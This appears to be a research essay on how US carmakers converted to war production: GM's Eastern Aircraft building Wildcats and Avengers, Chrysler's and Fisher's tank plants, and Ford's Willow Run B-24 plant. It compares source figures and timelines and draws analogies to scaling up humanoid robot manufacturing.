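General Motors formed the division on 21 January 1942. The Navy sent a letter of intent for the Avenger on 5 February and one for the Wildcat on 9 February, and signed contracts in late March. *Aviation Ancestry* (In Flight USA, 2013) instead dates the Wildcat contract, for 1,800 aircraft, to 18 April. The letters of intent are the best starting point for dating the conversion, because the plants began clearing their floors before the contracts were signed.

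The division made the Wildcat mostly under one roof at Linden and spread the larger Avenger over four plants.

| Plant | Product before 1942 | Work for Eastern Aircraft | Early milestone in 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linden, New Jersey | Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac cars | Most Wildcat parts; final assembly | First Wildcat flew on 31 August |
| Trenton, New Jersey | Door handles, window cranks, trim | Avenger centre fuselage; final assembly | First Avenger flew on 11 November |
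| Tarrytown, New York | Chevrolet bodies | Avenger wings, canopies, engine mounts | First set of wings shipped on 1 October |
| Baltimore, Maryland | Chevrolet bodies | Avenger rear fuselage and tail surfaces | First rear fuselage finished on 29 July |
| Bloomfield, New Jersey | Car batteries | Cables, tubing and hydraulics for both aircraft | First Wildcat set shipped on 4 July |

Workers took out conveyors, ovens, presses and hundreds of body fixtures, then greased and tagged them for storage. Trenton's old equipment went into a new 182,000-square-foot warehouse. At Linden, General Motors raised the roof by 26 feet to fit overhead cranes (General Aviation News, 2020). It also built an airfield across the road from the Linden plant, and Trenton needed one too.

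Tarrytown eventually reused about 40 percent of the old equipment it had put into storage. Machines that had bent decorative mouldings for cars also worked well for bending stringers, the long thin strips that stiffen an aircraft's skin. Most other aircraft plants hammered these out by hand. Painting and upholstery also carried over well. The Bloomfield plant, which kept making batteries until 1 May, could reuse hardly any of its battery-making tools.

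The plants still had to buy a lot of equipment. In the spring of 1942 Tarrytown ordered 375 new machines and 2,155 new tools. Its buyers searched the country for a large hydraulic press and did not have one installed until December, two months after the plant shipped its first wings.

### What Grumman could and could not teach

Grumman let supervisors, engineers and foremen from General Motors work beside its employees on its Long Island assembly line for weeks, where they learned to rivet skins and splice cables. They returned with sketches and photographs of Grumman's tools and trained others. Grumman also agreed to supply a complete example of each aircraft and ten "PK ships", which its workers had put together with Parker-Kalon screws instead of rivets so that trainees could take them apart and reassemble them. The first production aircraft from General Motors' Eastern division were also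 to use parts made by Grumman.

The Wildcat had 10,963 parts, and Grumman could not supply a full set of drawings of the kind a car factory uses. Grumman relied on skilled workers who could interpret loose instructions, whereas General Motors wanted every dimension on paper so that a newly trained worker could make the part. The Navy also required each company's parts to fit the other's aircraft. Eastern's engineers therefore had to measure actual parts and draw them at full size, a process that aircraft builders and shipbuilders call lofting.

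This work took far longer than emptying the factories. At one stage, Tarrytown had six sets of specifications for the same assemblies. At the end of 1942, although both aircraft were flying, Eastern still had no reliable parts list for either. Workers built planes with improvised tools and sorted through parts to find ones that fit.

Under its agreement with Grumman and the Navy, the Eastern division could not use Grumman's subcontractors or recruit from other aircraft companies, so it had to find new suppliers and train nearly all its workers. Welders needed a Navy certificate, and the course at Tarrytown lasted 400 hours. By the end of 1942 Eastern employed 22,848 people, twice the five plants' peacetime peak.

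### From first flight to full output

The first Wildcat flew on 31 August 1942, a month ahead of schedule and less than seven months after the Navy's letter of intent. The first Avenger took a little over nine months. These are real times to a first plane, but both planes were largely handmade. Linden's workers built the Wildcat before the plant had some of its departments, and inspectors had it taken apart and refitted several times.

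The Avenger's first flight nearly ended in a crash. When the test pilot switched to a reserve tank, no fuel came through, because a worker had installed the fuel selector valve backwards and "on" meant "off". The pilot glided in and landed across the wind without damage. In a car, the mistake would have been a nuisance for an inspector or dealer to fix. The near miss helped teach the workforce why aircraft standards were stricter.

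General Motors delivered 23 Wildcats in 1942, against a schedule of nine, and three Avengers. Output was still low in the first few months of 1943. Trenton's assembly line was unfinished, and workers pushed half-built bombers along the route by hand. Output then rose quickly. According to *Eastern Aircraft Division*, the company delivered 75 Avengers in June 1943, 100 in July and 215 in November. Trenton finished its thousandth Avenger in December and averaged roughly 310 a month from then until production ended in September 1945. Its highest monthly output was 400, in March 1945.

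Fewer figures are available for Linden. The plant built about 15 times as many Wildcats in December 1943 as in January, and output peaked in April 1944. It built about 5,800 during the war, an average of 200 a month from the start of 1943 until production stopped in May 1945, so the peak must have been well above 200 a month.

It is hard to say when the plants reached their planned rate, because the Navy kept raising it. In December 1942 the Navy increased the bomber schedule by half. It also kept changing the aircraft. A month before Linden's first Wildcat flew, the Navy asked for an improved version with a more powerful engine, and in 1943 the plant had to start producing it while still building the old one. A car company would have shut the line to retool for a change of that size. By the end of 1943, Trenton had dealt with more than 500 design changes to the Avenger.

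One of those changes nearly stopped the bomber programme. In late summer 1943 the Navy wanted machine guns in the Avenger's wings, and Tarrytown spent six difficult weeks retooling for them. Trenton was down to its last three sets of old wings when the new ones began to arrive. In October Trenton missed its schedule, as did Linden, which had missed one before.

The division caught up in December, 22 months after the letters of intent, and delivered more of both aircraft than the Navy had asked for. Production at Linden peaked four months later, so 22 to 26 months is a sensible estimate of how long Eastern took to reach its planned rate. Grumman had stopped making both aircraft by the end of 1943, which supports this estimate because the Navy would hardly have allowed that if it still doubted the converted plants. The converted plants went on to build 7,546 Avengers, 77 percent of all Avengers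 built.

Much of the increase came from car-industry methods, once engineers understood the aircraft well enough to apply them. They divided big jobs into small ones that new workers could learn quickly. The Baltimore plant split the Avenger's rear section into 385 subassembly operations, with about 222 types of jig. At Linden, a new fixture cut the time to assemble a Wildcat's fin from nearly two hours to 20 minutes. Trenton put its final assembly jigs on a moving line, while most aircraft makers kept theirs in fixed rows. Managers had warned the plants not to use car techniques until they knew why Grumman built the planes as it did. This was probably good advice, and most of the gains came in the second year.

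### Why some plants changed faster than others

All the products with good records already existed in some form when the car companies took them on, which saved a great deal of time. Eastern started with an aircraft that already flew, the Wildcat, and Saginaw with an existing type of machine gun. These cases therefore can't show how long a car plant would take to both develop a new machine and mass-produce it.

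A factory needed more than a proven design. The Wildcat was already in service, yet Eastern had to redraw it part by part before it could build the plane in quantity. Cadillac avoided most of this work because the tank used Cadillac's own engine and gearbox, for which it already had drawings and tooling. This is probably the main reason its tank line reached full output in eight to ten months, while Eastern's aircraft lines took about two years. Aircraft also have many more parts than light tanks, and those parts are lighter and less familiar to carmakers.

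Freedom to change the design also mattered. Saginaw could turn eight machined parts into one casting because the Army accepted the result. Eastern had to match Grumman's parts exactly at first, and its engineers took charge of the Wildcat's design only in 1943. The Navy could also change the aircraft whenever combat reports called for it. Manufacturers were best off when they could simplify a product and the customer then left the design alone, but few had that arrangement for long during the war.

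The Avenger took about ten weeks longer than the Wildcat to reach its first flight. It was the newer design, and Grumman was still bringing it into production when Eastern began copying it, which may explain some of the delay. But the Avenger was also bigger, and its major sections had to come together from three cities. The comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

A company converting a car plant to robots today would be in roughly Eastern's position if its robots worked but skilled technicians still adjusted each one by hand. It would have a machine worth copying but would still need complete drawings, tooling and suppliers. If the design came from a firm that already built robots on a production line with interchangeable parts, the plant could start much further along than Linden did.

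## Chrysler's Detroit tank plant

Chrysler had much less to go on when it agreed in the summer of 1940 to build medium tanks for the Army than Eastern Aircraft, which had a working aeroplane to copy. Between 1920 and 1935 the Army had built only 35 tanks, all with hand tools and to different designs, according to Wanek, and in 1940 it had 28 ready for combat. Its Ordnance Department had no plan for producing tanks in quantity, and its two educational orders for tanks had helped little. The War Department turned first to locomotive makers, which could handle heavy metalwork but built only a few specialised machines at a time. William Knudsen, then in his first week in Washington, thought the job needed a carmaker.

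He telephoned K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler. In *Enough and On Time*, Bos and Talbot (2001) repeat the legend that Keller said yes and then asked where he could see a tank. His engineers saw their first one at the Army's arsenal at Rock Island, Illinois, and took home the blueprints of the newest design, the M2A1. They built a full-size wooden model in four and a half weeks. Chrysler signed a contract on 15 August 1940 to run a new government-owned plant in Warren Township, on farmland just north of Detroit.

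### Why Chrysler did not convert a car plant

Tanks were a poor fit for a car factory, mainly because of their weight. The M3, the first model Chrysler built in quantity, weighed more than 28 tons. A wartime photograph, Detroit Public Library's *M3 military tank on hoist at Chrysler tank arsenal*, shows a 50-ton crane lowering one onto a railway wagon. Inside the plant, overhead cranes carried heavy parts to the three main assembly lines, according to the caption of Detroit Public Library's *Workers assembling M3 military tanks at Chrysler tank arsenal*. Few car plants had buildings large and strong enough for this work. Wanek adds that tanks needed a completely different floor layout and many more machine tools. Drivers also had to test the finished tanks, and the hundred-acre site had room for a figure-eight concrete track where they could do so.

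The commercial reasons for a new government-owned plant were at least as strong. Chrysler had idle factory space in 1940, but Bos and Talbot explain that it preferred to save the space for future cars. Government ownership also removed the usual worry about being left with an idle factory after the war. Knudsen was still reluctant to cut civilian production, so Chrysler did not have to choose between cars and tanks. At its usual August preview in 1941, the company showed reporters its defence work, according to Time's *Chrysler's Sideshow* (1941).

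Other companies built medium tanks in old factories. *The Sherman Makers*, an enthusiast's history of the tank plants, dates the first M3s from Pressed Steel Car, a maker of railway wagons, to June 1941, a month before Chrysler's plant shipped any. Ford built 1,690 M4 Shermans, the M3's successor, at Highland Park, its old Model T factory, between June 1942 and October 1943, or about a hundred a month, alongside some tank destroyers. Chrysler's plant shipped more than that total in the first three months of 1943. Ford's orders may have been smaller, so Highland Park might have been able to build more. But the comparison does suggest that a new plant was necessary only for very high output.

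The arguments about cranes and floors would not apply to robots, but a carmaker whose cars are selling well would have the same commercial reason as Chrysler to ask for a new building.

### From farmland to 15 tanks a day

The government agreed to spend $21 million to build and tool the plant and to pay $33,500 for each tank. A news report of the time, Papers Past's *American Tanks*, put the total contract at $53.5 million, which implies a first order of roughly a thousand tanks.

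Workers began preparing the ground on 11 September 1940 and started on the steel frame two months later. Albert Kahn, Detroit's best-known industrial architect, had designed a hall of 1.1 million square feet. In December the builders worked in knee-deep mud. Workers started moving heavy machinery in in late January 1941, before the last wall was up. For several weeks a steam locomotive heated the building because the power plant was unfinished.

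Chrysler drove its pilot tank a short distance inside the plant on 11 April 1941, just under eight months after signing the contract. On 24 April it showed two tanks to a crowd of two thousand, and one of them knocked down telephone poles and a house built for the occasion. *Chrysler Shipments of War Products*, a month-by-month table from the company's archives, begins with seven tanks in July. *The Sherman Makers* describes tanks coming off the line in April, but the plant had only 230 hourly workers when the first tank was finished. Chrysler therefore took about eight months to produce a pilot tank and eleven to produce tanks that the Army could use.

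Output then rose steadily, to 50 tanks in August, 237 in December and 381 in April 1942. Time's *Tanks Please*, written in 1941 when Chrysler was making seven tanks a day, gave the planned maximum output as 15 a day. That is 375 a month, assuming 25 working days, and the plant first passed that figure in April 1942. By this measure, the plant took 20 months to reach its planned rate.

By then the Army wanted many more. Chrysler had begun building a second assembly bay in March 1942. In December, 28 months after the contract, the plant shipped 896 tanks, its highest monthly total of the war. Bos and Talbot give 907, perhaps because they counted finished tanks rather than shipped ones.

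### A new hall fed by old shops

The plant needed more than 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special jigs and fixtures. Keller recalled after the war that the plant "never once had" all the machine tools its schedules required.

Knudsen had proposed what Keller called a "self-contained" arsenal, but the plant gradually became a place for final assembly. As other factories converted to war work, they sent it more and more of the parts, and eventually it had over 700 suppliers. Several of the most important were Chrysler's own car plants.

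The hardest mechanical work was in the transmission and final drive, the gears that carry power from the engine to the tracks. They accounted for more than half of the mechanical work in an M4, according to a Chrysler caption in Detroit Public Library's *Workers assembling transmission and final drive on M4 military tank*. Chrysler made them for its own tanks from the beginning and also sold them to other tank makers. *Chrysler Kokomo Transmission Plant During World War Two* suggests, based on a wartime list of factories, that some of the gears probably came from Chrysler's existing transmission plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Chrysler's Dodge division made suspension parts, and its De Soto division made parts for the mechanism that absorbs the gun's recoil.

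From the summer of 1942 Chrysler supplied the engines too. The M3 ran on a Continental radial aircraft engine, and there were not enough of these for all the tanks the Army had ordered. Chrysler's engineers therefore joined five six-cylinder engines to drive one shaft, according to Jackson's *The American Automobile Industry in World War Two*. The Jefferson Avenue car plant in Detroit, which had shipped industrial engines throughout 1941, shipped the first 212 of these "multi-bank" engines in July 1942. In December it shipped 1,057, which contained more than 5,000 six-cylinder engines in total. Cadillac had similarly put its car engines into the M5.

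Chrysler had to lengthen the tank's hull to fit the engine, and the US Army did not like the engine, so most of the tanks that used it went to Britain. But it let a converted car plant relieve the shortage with engines of a kind it knew how to make.

The Detroit plant therefore combined new construction with conversion. Workers put the tanks together in a new hall, using gears and engines from converted shops. Robot production might well divide in a similar way, with assembly in whatever building is convenient and the harder work in the plants that cut the gears and wind the motors.

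### Two tank designs replaced

The Army decided that the M2A1 tank was obsolete, and engineers from Chrysler and the Ordnance Department started on a larger one, the M3. "The first design was scrapped before we could begin," Keller said in 1948. Chrysler lost its wooden model and whatever production plans it had based on the M2A1 blueprints, but it kept the contract and the site.

The change probably caused little delay. The wasted work on the model took four and a half weeks, but nobody could have installed machines before late January 1941, and the engineers developed the M3 while the building went up. A settled design would have let Chrysler start on its fixtures sooner, though, so the real loss may have been somewhat longer.

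The M3 was also short-lived. Its main gun was in the side of the hull and could not swing all the way round, so the Army wanted the M4, which had its gun in a turret. Chrysler built 3,352 tanks of the M3 series over 14 months before it stopped, so the replacement was slower than Wanek suggests in writing that Chrysler had barely started making the M3 when it was labelled obsolete and replaced. Wanek's account may still be fair as a description of Army opinion.

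To change from the M3 to the M4, Chrysler had to fit a new multi-bank engine and weld the hull instead of riveting it. It introduced the engine first, in a lengthened M3 that it began building in June 1942. It built 109 of these before the last M3 left the plant in August. Its workers could practise installing the engine in a tank they already knew.

Jackson gives monthly output for the M3 series. Subtracting it from the company's total shipments gives a rough count of the first M4s.

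| Month in 1942 | M3 series built | All tanks shipped | M4s, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 400 | 401 | none |
| June | 457 | 450 | none |
| July | 390 | 405 | about 15 |
| August | 31 | 200 | about 170 |
| September | 0 | 492 | 492 |

Bos and Talbot call the retooling remarkable because Chrysler managed it "without interrupting production". Donald Nelson said that no other feat of manufacturing had amazed him as much. The plant never stopped, but in August it shipped fewer than half as many tanks as in June. It shipped 605 tanks in July and August together, 295 fewer than it would have at June's rate. That is about three weeks' output, or closer to a month's if output would otherwise have kept rising. A steel shortage that summer may have caused some of the shortfall.

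Three or four weeks is still very little time to switch to a new hull and a new engine. Chrysler could keep the cranes, the test track, most of its machine tools and a trained workforce, and it went on making its own transmissions and final drives. It presumably had to scrap the fixtures for the riveted hull and the mountings for the radial engine. The new assembly bay probably also helped by giving the company room to set up M4 work while M3s were still being built on the old lines.

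For robot makers, this is more encouraging than the carmakers' general complaints about design changes. Replacing a model is fairly cheap if the drivetrain carries over and the factory can build both models for a while. It would be much more expensive if the new robot needed different joints and motors, because the parts plants would have to change too.

### Fisher Body's quicker start

General Motors built a second big tank plant a year later. Its Fisher Body division, which made car bodies, broke ground at Grand Blanc, Michigan, in January 1942 and began producing M4 tanks there in July, according to Jackson's *The Fisher Body Grand Blanc, MI Tank Arsenal in World War Two* (2015). *The Sherman Makers* dates both events earlier, but Jackson's monthly counts make his dates more convincing.

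Before the new building was ready, Fisher's existing body plant in Flint, four and a half miles away, made the jigs, fixtures and other tooling and set up a prototype line. That line built four tanks in April and 16 in May, two months ahead of schedule. An ordinary car-body plant therefore built complete Shermans, though only a few, before the new tank plant built any. These first tanks were much like the tool-room tanks that George Mulligan described to the trade editors.

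Fisher took six months to go from groundbreaking to producing tanks on its new line, while Chrysler had taken ten, from September 1940 to July 1941. Fisher's building was less than half the size, at 452,000 square feet, and its managers could study Chrysler's plant, which *The Sherman Makers* describes as the model for theirs. They also had a head start, since General Motors had announced in 1941 that it was preparing to build medium tanks. A company building a second robot plant could probably save time by studying the first, provided the first plant's owner let competitors in.

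The Chrysler and Fisher plants together built 35,371 tanks, according to Wanek. That was 40 percent of the national total and three-quarters of the tanks from plants run by the car industry. Most of the carmakers' tank output is therefore not evidence of conversion, because it came from new assembly plants.

### Short of steel, then short of orders

By the middle of 1942 the factories could use more steel than the mills could supply. About nine-tenths of a tank's components required high-grade alloy steel. The Ordnance Department changed the composition of many parts to use less of the scarce alloys, with little harm to the armour or to the reliability of the parts inside.

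That summer Time's *Production Tripped Up* warned that the Chrysler plant "may grind to a stop within a few weeks" for lack of steel. It blamed the government for building munitions plants much faster than steel mills. Steel capacity had grown by only a tenth, and Nelson admitted there were not enough raw materials to run the existing plants at full speed. His planning chief, Robert Nathan, wanted to tear down some half-built factories and reuse the metal. The Chrysler plant did not stop, but the warning came so close to the change of model that it is hard to separate any effect of the steel shortage on August's output from that of the changeover.

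In November 1942 the shortage reached the steel tracks that tanks run on. Wanek reports that it delayed more than 10,000 tanks. That figure must be far too high, since it would be 40 percent of all the tanks the country built that year. But the shortage was real, and Chrysler's shipments fit it quite well. The plant shipped 489 tanks in November and 896 in December. If some of the December tanks had been waiting for tracks since November, the two-month average of about 690 is a better guide to what the plant could produce in a month, and it is close to the plant's best month in 1943, which was 687. Shipments of multi-bank engines also jumped that December, so a lack of engines may have delayed tanks as well. Either way, the December record probably overstates the rate that the plant and its suppliers could keep up.

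The Army began cutting its tank requirements in the autumn of 1942, partly because of shortages of nickel, copper, aluminium and rubber. It had already planned most of the reductions because it needed fewer tanks than President Roosevelt had asked for. By 1943 the country had 16 tank plants that could produce 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000. The government closed four plants by the end of the year. One plant, run by the farm machinery maker International Harvester to build a new medium tank called the M7, produced seven tanks before closing. *The Sherman Makers* attributes this failure to the tank, which nobody wanted, rather than to the factory.

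Chrysler's plant stayed open but averaged only 551 tanks a month in 1943. Shipments fell to 282 in September and to 38 in February 1944. Lower demand only partly explains these dips, because both came when Chrysler was changing models again. It finished its last multi-bank Shermans in September 1943 and stopped making their main successor in January 1944. In February it also modified 311 existing tanks, which kept some of its workforce busy. By December 1944 it was back up to 833 new tanks a month, so it could still produce at a high rate.

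A forecast made in 1943 by adding up the capacity of the 16 plants would have been nearly twice the country's peak tank output. A forecast of robot output based on the number of convertible car plants could be too high for the same reasons, if gearboxes ran short or customers wanted fewer robots than the plants could make.

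## Ford's Willow Run bomber plant

Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, is the usual example of an American carmaker building bombers. Like Chrysler's tank plant, it was a new factory built on farmland rather than a converted car plant. Ford took almost 19 months from the government's letter of intent to finish its first B-24, a four-engined heavy bomber. It took about three years to reach the planned production rate, while Chrysler and Eastern Aircraft had each taken about two years or less. Yet in 1944 Willow Run delivered more heavy bombers than any other factory in the country.

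### From a parts order to a bomber an hour

The Army Air Corps at first wanted Ford to make only parts for bombers. In the autumn of 1940, it planned three new factories that would together build an extra 100 B-24s a month, according to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*. Ford would make kits of parts. Consolidated Aircraft, the San Diego company that had designed the bomber, would assemble half of them in Fort Worth, Texas, and Douglas Aircraft would assemble the rest in Tulsa, Oklahoma.

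In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, went to San Diego with Edsel Ford, the company's president, to see how Consolidated built its planes. Strategos' *Willow Run*, a web page introducing Sorensen's own account, dates the visit to January 1940, but the Air Corps had not yet drawn up its plan then. Sorensen disliked what he saw. Workers assembled the planes outdoors, where the sun warped the parts, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history by The Henry Ford, a museum in Dearborn, Michigan. Sorensen could not promise that precise parts from Ford would fit planes built this way, so Ford offered to build complete bombers. Sorensen boasted that the company would finish one every hour.

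Aircraft makers thought Ford's plan was absurd. Existing plants could build one bomber a day at best. Assembly Magazine's *How Ford's Willow Run Assembly Plant Helped Win World War II* quotes Dutch Kindelberger, the president of North American Aviation, as saying, "You can't expect a blacksmith to make a watch overnight." As a competitor, Kindelberger had his own reasons for doubting Ford, but he was right that Ford couldn't learn to build bombers quickly.

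The Air Corps sent Ford letters of intent on 21 February 1941, and Ford broke ground on 18 April, according to *Chronology*, a scholarly timeline of the plant and its housing. That spring the government more than tripled the whole group's planned output, to 350 bombers a month. Ford's share was now 200 complete aircraft and 150 kits.

The site was farmland Henry Ford owned near a creek called Willow Run. Albert Kahn, the architect of Chrysler's tank plant, designed a main building of 3.5 million square feet, about three times the size of Chrysler's. Sorensen's team moved model machines around a scale model until the layout suited them. They bent the building into an L to keep it out of the neighbouring county, so the assembly line needed two turntables to rotate each fuselage 90 degrees. Ford also built an airport with six runways next door.

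Builders sealed off each finished section with plywood while they worked on the next, and Ford began making parts in September 1941, five months after the groundbreaking. Ford took another year to complete its first bomber. So at Willow Run, as in Denain and Rivière's account of new factories, the building took less time than the production line inside it.

### A car-style line for an aircraft

Ford needed proper drawings before it could plan the line in detail, but it found drawings for only about four-fifths of the B-24, and many of those contradicted one another. Its engineers redrew the whole bomber, turning about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000. Eastern Aircraft's engineers also redrew the Wildcat, a much smaller plane.

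The engineers then divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and split these into 69 subassemblies. This let many crews work at once, each on a section it could reach from all sides, instead of crowding into one fuselage.

Workers first joined each fuselage to a centre wing section and landing gear. The aircraft then moved along four parallel lines, where crews added noses and tails, according to The Henry Ford's *Flow Chart for B-24 Production at the Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944*. The four lines merged into two for the wingtips and engines, then into one for finishing and fuelling. The plant had 136 conveyors, according to Assembly Magazine.

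Ford put a great deal of money and effort into large permanent fixtures. Consolidated had set up a temporary fixture around each centre wing section, whereas Ford left its fixtures in place and used overhead cranes to lift the sections in and out. The Henry Ford museum reports that Consolidated's method took 250 hours of labour and Ford's took one. One hour is hardly enough for all the work on a wing section, so the figures probably cover only setting the structure up and taking it out again.

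Ford's most disputed choice was to press the aluminium parts with hard steel dies. Aircraft makers used soft metal dies, which they believed were gentler on aluminium. A soft die wears out sooner, but a toolmaker can cast one fairly quickly and melt it down when the part changes. A steel die takes much longer to cut, so it is worth making only for a very large number of identical parts. Ford's steel dies did not damage the aluminium, and they produced more accurate parts. But the company had committed itself to expensive tooling for an aircraft that the Army was still changing.

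Ford also shipped B-24 bombers as knock-down kits, each of which held about 80 percent of the plane's parts and filled two lorry trailers. Willow Run sent 1,893 kits to plants in Tulsa and Fort Worth over the war. Ford's kits were late, so Consolidated had to supply both plants with kits from San Diego until they arrived.

### Counting the bombers

The Army Air Forces' statistical record, *Aircraft and Equipment*, lists the number of aircraft the services accepted from each plant by year, but not by month. Five factories built the B-24 after North American's Dallas plant began making it in 1942.

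| B-24s accepted | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Willow Run | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 | 1,486 |
| Consolidated, San Diego | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 | 631 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth | 9 | 1,123 | 1,611 | 0 |
| Douglas, Tulsa | 8 | 394 | 562 | 0 |
| North American, Dallas | 0 | 61 | 905 | 0 |

Willow Run averaged 108 complete bombers a month in 1943, 333 in 1944 and about 250 in the first half of 1945. It built 6,792 complete bombers in total. Ford's usual figure of 8,685 also includes bombers supplied as kits.

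Histories of the plant often put its 1942 output at 56 aircraft, and The Henry Ford museum repeats the number. The official count is 24. The other 32 were probably kits, or bombers that Ford had built but the Army had not yet accepted.

The museum's monthly figures for early 1943 also seem to include kits. They are 37 for January, 70 for February, 96 for March and 146 for April, or 349 in all. If those were all complete bombers, the official total for the year would leave 942 for the other eight months, fewer than 120 a month. Output would have had to drop sharply after April, yet the museum describes it as climbing all year. Ford certainly counted kits later. It celebrated its 6,000th B-24 in September 1944, although by the end of that year the services had accepted only 5,306 complete aircraft from Willow Run.

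Accounts of the plant's best month also disagree. *Chronology* puts the peak in March 1944, at one bomber every 63 minutes. The Henry Ford gives 453 aircraft in 468 working hours in April, or one every 62 minutes. History of War gives a peak of 428 but dates it to August. Spring is more likely than August, because the country's total heavy bomber deliveries peaked in March 1944 and had fallen by a sixth by August. The figure of 428 may leave out kits that are included in the 453.

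The rate of one bomber every 63 minutes applies only to working time. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week. If it had kept up that rate around the clock, it would have built nearly 700 bombers a month.

The figure of 650 bombers a month, which also appears in many accounts, was a plan. The Henry Ford's photograph caption *B-24 Liberator Assembly Line at Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant* states that 650 left the line every month by the end of 1944. That is impossible, because all American factories together delivered 852 heavy bombers in December 1944, and the three plants building the other main type, the B-17, had together averaged 446 a month that year. According to the museum's longer history, Ford was planning for 650 in September 1944, when the government cut its orders. Assembly Magazine calls 650 the plant's capacity, which might be right, but nobody ever tested it.

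### Nineteen months, then eighteen more

The first B-24 left the plant on 10 September 1942, according to *Chronology*. Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator bomber of World War II* says that Ford completed its first plane on 1 October and christened it "The Spirit of Ypsilanti". The September date comes from the better source, and Ford may have held the christening in October. The first plane was finished almost 19 months after the letters of intent.

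How long Willow Run took to reach its planned rate depends on which plan is used. The government's plan of spring 1941 called for 200 complete bombers a month. Ford finished its 1,000th bomber on 3 November 1943, and the services had accepted 1,315 by the end of December, so the plant was building about 160 a month in that period. Since the average for 1944 was 333 a month, Willow Run probably passed 200 around the end of 1943, 34 or 35 months after the letters of intent. After 37 months, it was building close to the one bomber an hour that Sorensen had planned.

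Early in the mobilisation, William Knudsen expected industry to need 18 months to get its tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, as Quigley recounts in an article for the Warfare History Network. Willow Run took almost 19 months for the first stage and about 18 for the second.

Willow Run finished its first bomber seven months after civilian car production stopped in February 1942, and its production peaked 25 months after the stop. Counting from that date leaves out the year in which Ford put up the building and began tooling it.

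According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, Ford started production later than most aircraft makers and needed more of their help than it had expected. But Consolidated's Fort Worth plant completed slightly fewer B-24s than Willow Run in 1943, even though Consolidated knew the bomber and had much of it delivered in kits. Ford's ignorance of aircraft therefore can't explain all of the delay.

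### Steel dies and a changing design

Ford's own explanation was that the Army kept changing the bomber. Wanek gives the cost of two sets of changes in hours of work.

| Changes to the B-24 | Engineering hours | Retooling hours |
|---|---|---|
| 372 changes to the initial design | 48,000 | 290,000 |
| Later changes to the nose turret, 1943 | 53,456 | 208,271 |

The 372 changes averaged about 900 hours each, but changes to the nose gun turret alone took more than three-quarters as much work as all 372 together. A new turret altered the shape of the nose, so Ford had to replace the dies for the surrounding panels and the fixtures that held those panels.

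The 372 changes took 338,000 hours of labour, about as much as the whole plant could supply in a day. In February 1943 it had 37,133 workers, who would have worked about 334,000 hours in one nine-hour day. Labour was not the only cost of the changes, however.

The main problem with the 372 changes was delay. Only engineers and toolmakers could do the retooling, and it would have taken a thousand toolmakers more than five weeks, even on the plant's standard 54-hour week. During that time they could not finish the tooling the plant still lacked, and assemblers could not rivet panels that the press shop had no dies for. A conventional aircraft plant lost less time because its skilled workers could trim parts by hand until they fitted.

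Steel dies made each design change slower and more expensive than soft dies would have. They were a poor choice in 1942 and 1943, when Ford was building few aircraft and the design was unsettled, but a much better one by 1944, when the plant was pressing parts for more than 300 bombers a month. Ford might have done better to start with soft dies and switch to steel part by part as the design settled, though it would have paid for many tools twice. A company that plans to build millions of humanoid robots will face the same choice, since it too will want hard tooling before its engineers have finished changing the design.

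### A workforce with nowhere to live

Willow Run was 35 miles west of Detroit, where most of the region's factory workers lived, and at first it had neither a main road nor a tram line. Buses made 165 trips a day from the city. The access roads opened only in September 1942, two days after the first bomber left the line, and the full expressway to Detroit officially opened in March 1945, less than four months before production ended.

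The government was just as slow to build housing. In May 1942 the National Housing Agency announced "Bomber City", a permanent town of 6,000 homes. By late August the War Production Board had cut the plan to 2,500. That same week the state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant in crowded and unsanitary conditions. In October the government switched to temporary housing at the request of the United Automobile Workers. Dormitories for single workers opened in February 1943, and the first family flats opened that August, 28 months after the plant's groundbreaking. The family housing accepted no Black tenants until July 1944, which probably made the plant's shortage of workers worse.

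In February 1943 Edsel Ford told visiting senators that more than 10,000 employees had left Willow Run since the previous summer, about half of them for the armed forces, as Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reports. The plant had employed 22,435 people in June 1942. By February it employed 30,000 according to the newspaper, or 37,133 according to *Chronology*. Ford must therefore have hired somewhere between 17,000 and 25,000 people in eight months to replace those who left and expand the workforce.

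Ford recruited workers from across the Midwest and South. Few knew anything about aircraft, so Ford taught them in classrooms at the plant before they started work. Riveters needed special training, since each B-24 had more than 300,000 rivets in over 500 sizes. When a trained riveter left for the Army, Ford had to train a replacement for weeks.

In April 1943 Ford agreed to move some of the work to other factories. Its older plants and outside suppliers took over making many of the parts, and Willow Run concentrated on assembly, as Chrysler's tank plant had come to do.

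Very capable robots would not need housing, buses or months of training, so a robot plant might avoid most of these problems. But the first such plant would have to hire people or buy robots from someone else, because it would not yet have built its own.

### The Truman Committee and Ford's reply

By early 1943 the plant had become an embarrassment, and critics called it "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman of Missouri chaired a Senate committee investigating waste and delay in the defence programme. On 16 February he announced that the committee would look into Willow Run and a new Curtiss-Wright aircraft plant because there was "virtually no production at either plant", according to the Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943).

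That was a slight exaggeration. Ford had built 37 aircraft in January, probably including kits, against a planned 350 a month.

The senators inspected the plant on 19 February (Ann Arbor News, *The War Production Investigating Committee visits Willow Run Bomber Plant*, 1943). Edsel Ford gave them the figures on departures and explained the trouble with design changes. He also promised that before the end of the year the plant would build 20 bombers a day.

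The Henry Ford museum describes Truman as unimpressed by what he took for excuses. The newspaper account at the time was milder, reporting that committee members themselves blamed the shortage of workers and the design changes, and praised "vast improvements" over the past year. Both accounts may be accurate, since Truman did not speak for every member and could accept the explanation without being satisfied. The committee's report later that year harshly criticised Ford for building a line too much like a car plant's, against the advice of experienced aircraft builders.

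Ford never reached 20 bombers a day. It completed about six each working day in the last two months of 1943, and about 17 a day in its best month. The Office of War Information, the government's wartime news agency, made a much better forecast. It said in February 1943 that the plant was running at a small fraction of its potential but might reach its peak within a year, and the plant reached its peak 13 months later.

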